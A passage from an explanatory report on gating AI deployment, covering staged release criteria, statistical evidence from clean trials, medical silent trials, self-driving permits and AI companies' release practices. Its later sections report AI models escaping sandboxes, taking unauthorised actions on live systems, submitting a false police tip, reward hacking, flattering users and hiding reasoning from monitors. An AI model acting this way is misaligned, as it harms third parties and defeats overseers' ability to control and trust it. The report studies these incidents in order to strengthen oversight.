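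| 4, Assured | Carry out approved workflows, with continuous monitoring, replayable records and periodic review | Production |

The scale has no level for shadow mode, so an agent could go from a sandbox to advising staff before anyone had compared its answers with the staff's on live cases. Sure recommends that most companies start at levels 1 and 2, and that high-risk agents have a formal evaluation before level 3 or 4.

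The evaluation scores an agent on 12 dimensions, such as tool safety and failure behaviour. These scores also run from 0 to 4, but they rate the agent's controls. A score of 1 means a control depends on people, 3 means software enforces it, and 4 means the company can also monitor it and prove afterwards that it worked. High-risk dimensions should score at least 3 before production.

In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000. The person asking is allowed to create payments, but company policy requires a further approval above $50,000. The agent should prepare the payment without sending it and pass the request to an approver. The tester then adds the approval and reruns the same request, and the payment should go through. The second run is useful because a control that blocked every payment would pass the first.

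CAGE-1 is a proposed scale that has not been validated. The finance example, including the rise in its tool-safety score from 1 to 4, is illustrative. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents but reports no such trial, so there is no evidence yet that agents with higher scores do less harm. The levels describe which controls exist, not how often the agent errs, so a company that adopts them still has to decide how many errors it will accept.

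### Setting a gate before the results arrive

Each stage needs entry and exit criteria. Entry criteria are the things that must be in place before the stage starts. For a canary release, they might include a rehearsed off switch, a complete log and enough staff to audit the results. Exit criteria are the results that allow the system to move to the next stage, such as no more than a set number of serious errors in a fixed number of cases. The plan should also list events that end the stage early.

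One measure is rarely enough, since counting only wrong refunds would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses every refund. Qi and colleagues recommend judging releases by signals from the process as well as the outcome, including broken constraints, incomplete traces and the success rate of attacks. An agent might pay 3,000 refunds correctly but also try 40 times to open strangers' orders. If the gateway refused all 40 attempts, the count of wrong refunds would still be zero and would not reveal them.

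The team that built the system should present the evidence, but somebody else should make the decision, because the team has often promised a launch date. At the retailer, the finance director could decide on any gate that raises the possible loss, and a security engineer could have a veto. CAGE-1 includes a deployment decision record with five possible outcomes: approval, restriction, remediation, rejection and continued monitoring. This is a sensible template, because a decision-maker who can only answer "yes" or "no" is under pressure to say yes.

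The organisation should set its thresholds before anyone sees the results, because afterwards almost any failure can look like an exception. People may say that the customer wrote unclearly, the carrier's website was down, or the engineers have already fixed the bug. Some of these explanations will be true, but customers will write unclearly in production too. There is also a statistical reason to set thresholds early, which depends on how much evidence a clean record provides.

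### The rule of three

Suppose that every action has the same chance *p* of a serious failure, and that the actions are independent. The chance of getting through *n* actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

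**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a system has no failures in 300 cases, the rule of three lets its owner say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. With no failures in 3,000 cases, that limit falls to 0.1%. This may still be a lot of failures, because 0.1% of a million actions is 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that an AI agent rarely causes disasters would likewise take a very long pilot, which is another reason to cap losses.

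A gate that allows no failures is strict. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. The organisation could instead plan a trial of about 4,750 cases and allow one failure, which would support the same claim.

But it shouldn't plan for 3,000 cases, see one failure and then decide to continue to 4,750. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that probability.

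### What breaks the inference

The rule of three often makes a system look safer than it is, because real trials don't meet its assumptions. For example, cases may not be independent. If 300 customers each return ten similar items, the agent has handled 3,000 refunds but only about 300 different situations, so a record with no failures supports a failure rate closer to "below 1%" than "below 0.1%".

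Pilot users may also be easier to serve than everyone else, especially if they are employees who volunteered. Choosing pilot users at random mostly solves this problem, but a trial in March still won't show how the system handles the Christmas rush.

A failure rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't apply to attackers, who repeat whatever works. The retailer needs separate tests by people trying to break the system, though the results apply mainly to the kinds of attack they tried.

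A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model after 2,900 clean cases in a 3,000-case trial, another 100 clean cases with the new model don't complete the trial.

Finally, the rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. If auditors notice only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean cases support "below 0.2%".

### One refund agent, from first test to production

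Suppose the larger retailer wants a new agent to handle refunds for unwanted goods, about 1,000 a day. The numbers in this example are invented. The retailer counts an error as serious if the agent pays a refund twice, pays the wrong person, or makes a decision that is wrong by more than $50. It sets the thresholds before the first test.

| Stage | Threshold for moving on | Result | Limit the retailer then relaxes |
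|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | At most 30 serious errors on 3,000 past requests | 18 | The agent may use tools, on invented accounts |
| Sandbox | No forbidden payments in 300 simulated attacks and breakdowns | None | It may read live orders |
| Shadow mode | No more serious errors than staff on the same 3,000 live requests | 6 by the agent, 11 by staff | Staff may see its recommendations |
| Advice only | No more serious errors by staff with advice than by staff without it, on 2,000 requests each | 5 with advice, 8 without | It may prepare refunds of up to $100 for approval |
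| Action with approval | At most 4 serious errors in 2,000 prepared refunds, including those reviewers catch | 1 | It may pay 10% of refunds without approval, still up to $100 each |
| Canary release, first attempt | No serious errors in 3,000 refunds | 4 in the first 1,200 | None. Every refund needs approval again |
| Canary release, second attempt | No serious errors in 3,000 refunds | None | Its share rises to 50% of refunds up to $100, and later to all of them |

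In shadow mode, the judges don't know which decisions came from the agent, because knowing might make them harsher or more lenient towards it. In the advice stage, the retailer assigns requests at random to the two groups of staff. Five errors with the advice against eight without it is too small a difference to show that the advice helps, but the result makes it unlikely that the advice doubles the number of errors.

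The first canary release fails after 12 days. All four errors are double payments. A refund can take an hour to appear on the order record, and some customers write again within that hour to ask where their money is. The agent sees no refund and pays a second time. The gateway checks for earlier refunds in the same record, so it lets the payment through.

This fault did not show up in the earlier stages. In shadow mode the agent made no payments, so none could be late. During the approval stage, each request waited several hours for a reviewer. By the time the gateway made its final check on a repeated request, the first payment was on the record and the gateway refused the second. Its log showed nine such refusals, but nobody had asked why they happened.

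The four double payments cost at most $400 because of the $100 cap. At full volume, rather than a 10% share, there would have been about 40 of them in the same 12 days.

The finance director sends the agent back to the approval stage, so customers still get their refunds. Engineers change the payment service to record each refund before paying it. They then repeat the sandbox tests with an artificial delay, to check that the old version fails and the new one doesn't. The agent can skip the offline and shadow tests, because neither its model nor the incoming requests have changed. But it has to restart the canary release from zero, since the 1,196 refunds without a serious error came from a system with a known fault.

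The second attempt supports a serious error rate below 0.1%. At 1,000 refunds a day, that could still mean up to 365 serious errors a year, so the retailer keeps the $100 cap, which limits the yearly loss from wrong payments to about $36,500. The retailer has no evidence about how the agent handles larger refunds, so before raising the cap to $500 it should run another canary release with refunds of that size. It should not raise the cap and the volume in the same week, because it would then be hard to tell which change caused a new problem.

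### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have more experience with shadow mode, which they usually call a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model examined ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys, and predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

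In an offline test, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Between August and December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients, whose doctors treated them without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

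The researchers first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but giving the model both facts barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. The offline test couldn't have revealed the problem, because its images came from the same collection as the training data.

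The trial also shows why a gate needs more than one measure. The doctors wanted the model to detect at least 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would be especially harmful. In the failed trial it detected 100% because it flagged everything, so a gate with only this threshold would have passed a useless model.

Even the successful trial provided less evidence than it seems to. Its 75 observations of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 patients. Six of the observations were from girls, and the model detected all six, which Kwong and colleagues report as 100% sensitivity. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula shows that the model could still miss up to 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls, even if all six observations were independent.

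Good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (2025) covers 794 patients at three hospitals, where 12%, 5% and 67% had surgery. In its second trial, the Toronto model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54% (the share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly cleared). At that sensitivity and specificity, about 10% of its warnings would be right at the hospital where 5% of patients had surgery, and about 81% at the hospital where 67% did. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of such local evidence a major gap.

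Silent trials also seem easier to approve than live ones. In an English evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays, hospital governance teams could approve the silent trial as a service evaluation because it didn't change anyone's care. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), the results then helped set up the software and prepare its safety documents.

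The path to full release is longer in medicine than it usually is for AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends testing a model on patients from other places and periods before the silent trial, and running a randomised trial after a small study of how clinicians use the model. A retailer can run a similar randomised trial with little extra effort by picking the customers for its canary release at random and comparing their complaints and refunds with those of other customers.

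Medicine doesn't offer ready-made thresholds for moving a system to the next stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on medical AI in use, finds that methods for silent trials still vary and lack a common standard. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, finds that hospitals also lack complete standards for how often to check for a decline in performance and when to act on one.

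### Self-driving permits in California

Self-driving cars are a harder test of the staged approach, because their failures can kill people. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

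Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, a company must test its self-driving cars in controlled conditions before using public roads. It can't charge the public for rides during testing, so it has a strong reason to reach deployment quickly. The DMV decides whether to allow deployment, and must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

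California will be the only US state to require a fixed number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The state requires 100,000 miles in total for an ordinary driverless car, which need not be crash-free. That is far too few to prove statistically that the cars are safe. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, or one every 526,000 miles. By the rule of three, a company would need almost 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its cars do better.

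The mileage requirement is still useful as a minimum amount of experience. The miles must cover the full range of conditions in which the company plans to operate. The company must also report collisions and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A similar combination could work for AI agents. An impatient team would find it hard to argue for less than a fixed minimum, and the safety case covers risks the trial was too small to measure.

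California can also move a company back a stage. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* allows the department to reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or to require a test driver in the car again. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. A testing permit lasts two years, but a deployment permit doesn't expire, so after deployment the department can act only if it notices a problem.

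### Which changes require retesting?

A company with a California deployment permit must apply again before it changes the level of automation, adds a new type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, expands to a new area, removes a restriction (such as one on bad weather), introduces a new vehicle model, or changes its operating days or hours. For most cars, the company must also drive another 25,000 test miles, half the distance required in an original phase.

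Ordinary software updates aren't on the list. The company must promise to make updates that improve safety, but validation is left to the company. This is reasonable because requiring 25,000 miles for every fix would keep known faults on the road longer. But an update can also introduce a fault, and the DMV might learn of it only after a collision.

A new model is probably the change to an AI agent that most needs retesting, and it is easy to miss because the supplier may switch models automatically. The Australian Government advises its agencies to find out what automatic model updates would do in production and whether the updates can be turned off, and to record the reason for each update. The retailer should keep the same model version throughout a trial so that it knows which system the results apply to.

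After a change, the retailer should go back to the earliest stage whose evidence the change could have undermined:

| Change | Earliest stage to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or major changes to its instructions | Offline tests | The agent may now get familiar cases wrong |
| New tool or wider permission | Sandbox | It can make mistakes that were impossible before |
| New data source, file format, country or language | Shadow mode, after offline tests on any examples available | Live inputs may no longer resemble the earlier ones |
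| New screen or new reviewers | Advice only, or action with approval | People may notice different mistakes |
| Higher volume or a higher cap | Canary release | More can go wrong before anyone stops it |

The agent should normally repeat the later stages too, but they can be shorter if the change is small. Engineers can usually tighten a limit without waiting for a test. If they find a security flaw in the refund agent, they can require approval for every payment that afternoon, install the fix, and let the agent make payments without approval again after a new canary release.

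A system may also need retesting even if its owner hasn't changed it. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the appointments had changed. The model's most useful predictor had been whether staff gave a reason for the appointment. Staff left the reason out for about 13% to 15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5% or 6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions.

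The refund agent could lose accuracy in the same way if the retailer rewrote its returns form. The retailer could check for this every three months by having staff decide 300 recent requests without seeing the agent's answers. If the agent made no serious errors on those requests, that would support only the claim that its serious error rate is below 1%, but a sudden fall in performance like the one in Toronto would be obvious within the first few dozen requests.

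## How do AI companies stage their own releases?

The retailer buys the model inside its agents from an AI company, which has to decide for itself when the model is ready. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually passes through four stages.

| Stage | Who or what uses the model | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | Automated training tasks and tests | Part of its safety training, and safeguards that testers have switched off |
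| Internal use | The company's employees | Tests as long and varied as the work employees give it |
| Selected outside users | Specialist testers and early customers | Some of the filters that block dangerous requests |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Evidence about rare failures and unusual users |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines the last two stages under the term "external deployment". If employees use a model for real work before the company has finished testing it, the model is partly governed, like the parcel agent, but it can usually do much more.

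OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's main release gate. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, who also want to launch the model, approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

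This gate has affected training as well as release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while that assessment was still under way, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

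### Harm during training and evaluation

Testing a model can be risky even before it has customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Cybersecurity tests also normally run without the filters that stop a released model from helping with hacking, because testers want to know what the model can do. If such a test is connected to the internet, a model with fewer restraints than any available to customers can reach real systems.

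Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by one outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests with internet access. In August, staff found the fourth incident in those tests, where it had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

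Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's security and its models' behaviour. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task, and may have explained away evidence that the systems they saw were real.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added software that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to adopt new rules:

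- The test should run in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model should first try to escape from the sandbox, so that people can fix any weakness it finds.
- Someone should check that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it.
- The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as facts about the test.

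The last rule is easy to overlook. If a prompt wrongly tells a model that it has no internet access, the model has some reason to think that a real website it reaches is part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the sandbox fails to block access.

### False police tip and other website incidents

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a less severe group of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

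In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms.

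The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police first heard of it from Anthropic, in the week of the October report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the delay was nearly twelve weeks counted from the day of the tip.

The police have a good point, even though the tip did no apparent damage. Anthropic couldn't have known that the site would mark the tip as spam. If an officer had spent August looking for an imaginary witness, a prompt warning would have stopped the search, but the October warning would have come too late.

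Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Suspending access is a much firmer control than adding another line to the prompt, which is also why the retailer enforces its credit cap in a gateway. However, testers learn less about how an agent behaves on the live web when they test it without access.

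Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on general release since October 2025, so the incident wasn't caused by an unfinished model. Passing a release gate shows that a model is acceptable with the tools and limits its customers get. An employee who later connects the same model to random websites has created a new system, which needs its own check.

### Stopping and reversing training

A company can also intervene while training a model. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

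In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks with no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Unlike most rollbacks, this kind can restore the earlier state, provided the model hasn't acted on anything outside the training environment.

By April, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Staff had to fix those tasks before using them in training again. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

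An Anthropic experiment suggests that these flaws matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, then put it in simulated security tests. The trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Because the experiment concentrated the flawed tasks, it can't show how much a small number of them contributed to the real incidents. But it is a good reason to treat the quality of training tasks as a safety requirement.

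OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This control would apply during training, well before the company decides whether to release the model.

### Internal use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in detail how the company withdrew a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed.

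In one case, employees told the model to post the results of a programming contest entry only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit entries on GitHub, a public site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the entry publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, one of them from an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak probably helped the contest, but if the model had published something secret, OpenAI couldn't have taken it back.

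OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and built a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions and can pause the sequence.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. One of the misses it judged low in severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and that did no damage only because it timed out.

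OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Several automated layers look for signs of misbehaviour and pass serious cases to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in October that outside testing had found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI was using in July.

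Covering every run improves on sampling, but the commitment applies only above a capability threshold, and weaker models can still do harm. Anthropic's false police tip, for example, came from Haiku, its range of small, cheap models.

If a training monitor's alarm reduces a model's reward, the model may learn to avoid setting off the alarm while continuing the behaviour that triggered it. Anthropic modified its own training monitor to reduce this risk.

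### Limited-access releases

Giving a model to selected outsiders first resembles a canary release, but an AI company picks the outsiders for their skills or trustworthiness, whereas the retailer picks its canary customers at random. The retailer also gives those customers every protection, while an AI company may give outsiders a version with fewer protections so that they can do work the public version refuses.

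Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, before any general release. The company urged them not to run it unmonitored, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on the model. Some partners later received Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

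This is reasonable for a security team that must understand an attack to repair its software. But the company then depends on each partner's controls. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still developing rules for partners that already had access to Mythos 5, so those partners were using a partly governed system.

Limiting a release to a short list of trusted users reduces deliberate misuse, but does much less to prevent a mistake by the model. Even a specialist tester can lose control of one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems.

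Experts may also use a model very differently from the public. If 50 security teams used a model for a year without trouble, the company would have learned little about how it responds to a lonely teenager.

### The GPT-4o update

AI companies need an approval point before general release where they can stop a model over concerns nobody has measured. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

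OpenAI described the decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check their impression. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

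The numbers were misleading because people often like flattery, which can raise a sycophantic model's score in a test of what users prefer. The same kind of preference had also helped to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, and thought this had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI started returning users to the earlier version three days after the update. It also said it would change its release process:

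- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the test scores were good.
- Testers' impressions would count alongside the numbers in an explicit decision on the model's behaviour.
- Some users could volunteer for an extra trial before launch.
- OpenAI would add sycophancy to its release tests.

The second change is probably the most important, because a new test catches only the fault that prompted it. It is also the hardest to apply, because a company that let any tester's unease stop a launch would release very little. A workable rule might be to delay the launch until someone has investigated the concern, and to record who decided to go ahead and why. For GPT-4o, a few days of testing how the model responded to bad ideas might well have been enough.

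### How Anthropic released auto mode

A company can stage a single feature as well as a model. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example.

| When in 2026 | Who could use auto mode | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code users who wanted to try it | As a preview |
| From 14 August | Claude Code users on Pro, Max and Team plans | On by default in new sessions, unless they had fixed another setting |
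| From August | Enterprise and cloud customers | Optional at first, with notice before the default changed |
| From late October | Users of most other Claude apps on the same three plans | On by default |

Anthropic also used auto mode for its own employees' work in Claude Code, and its August announcement describes three actions that auto mode blocked. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. These cases show that auto mode can prevent serious accidents, but they don't show how often it fails to do so.

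The release included ways to return control to people. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers later, so that their administrators had time to review the change. In August, it expected to do this within about a month, but in an update on 22 October it was still promising to email these customers before the switch. Anthropic seems to have ordered the rollout more by who needs notice than by who faces the least risk, since a freelance developer on a Pro plan has no administrator to review the change.

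The extension to other apps is harder to assess because the test results in the August announcement apply only to Claude Code. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. But an agent that answers email makes different mistakes from one that edits code, so the coding results are only indirect evidence. Under the retailer's standard for new tools, this change would call for new sandbox tests.

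Some early users already treat messages as a special case. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval before sending comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so the users' caution is more informative than their praise.

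Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, turns auto mode off for this work and checks every tool call manually. The advice relies on reviewers being this attentive, but the 1,053 testers described earlier missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### What US state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both the release and internal use of frontier models. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time it releases a new frontier model, such a company must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also publish a framework explaining how it reviews those risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

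The company must send California's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It can start using a powerful model internally without the office's approval, as long as it follows its own framework and reports on the risks.

The company has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, mainly as ones involving injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The false police tip almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Even when an incident does qualify, the deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't push the company to look for problems sooner.

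Two more laws, in New York and Illinois, take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among the states. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company followed its own release gate, which outsiders usually can't do from a published framework.

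### Should the strongest models stay internal?

In November 2026, a dispute over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI became public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

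The employees' technical concerns were reward hacking and monitoring. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including ways around safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

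They disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, or to stop training new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

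Mills relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results that would show how severe the problems are. But the companies' own accounts support part of the story. OpenAI withdrew a model from its staff because the model kept working around restrictions, and Anthropic found models taking harmful actions to finish tests.

Those accounts also support Anthropic's point about internal use. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it and greatly reduces the number of people it can harm directly. That restriction wouldn't have prevented the false police tip or the contest submission, because both happened inside the companies. Employees may also give an internal model access to code, computing power and research that no customer could, and fewer outsiders could notice a fault.

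Anthropic's reply doesn't settle whether the company would actually hold back. Both companies have paused training this year, which is better evidence than a promise. But those pauses lasted weeks, and an indefinite pause would be a far greater sacrifice.

Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders only products built on them, for work in fields such as science and mathematics. This amounts to a scope limit on customers, and it could give the public many of the benefits with fewer opportunities for misuse. Employees would still use the unrestricted model, however, so the company would need its strictest monitoring for internal use.
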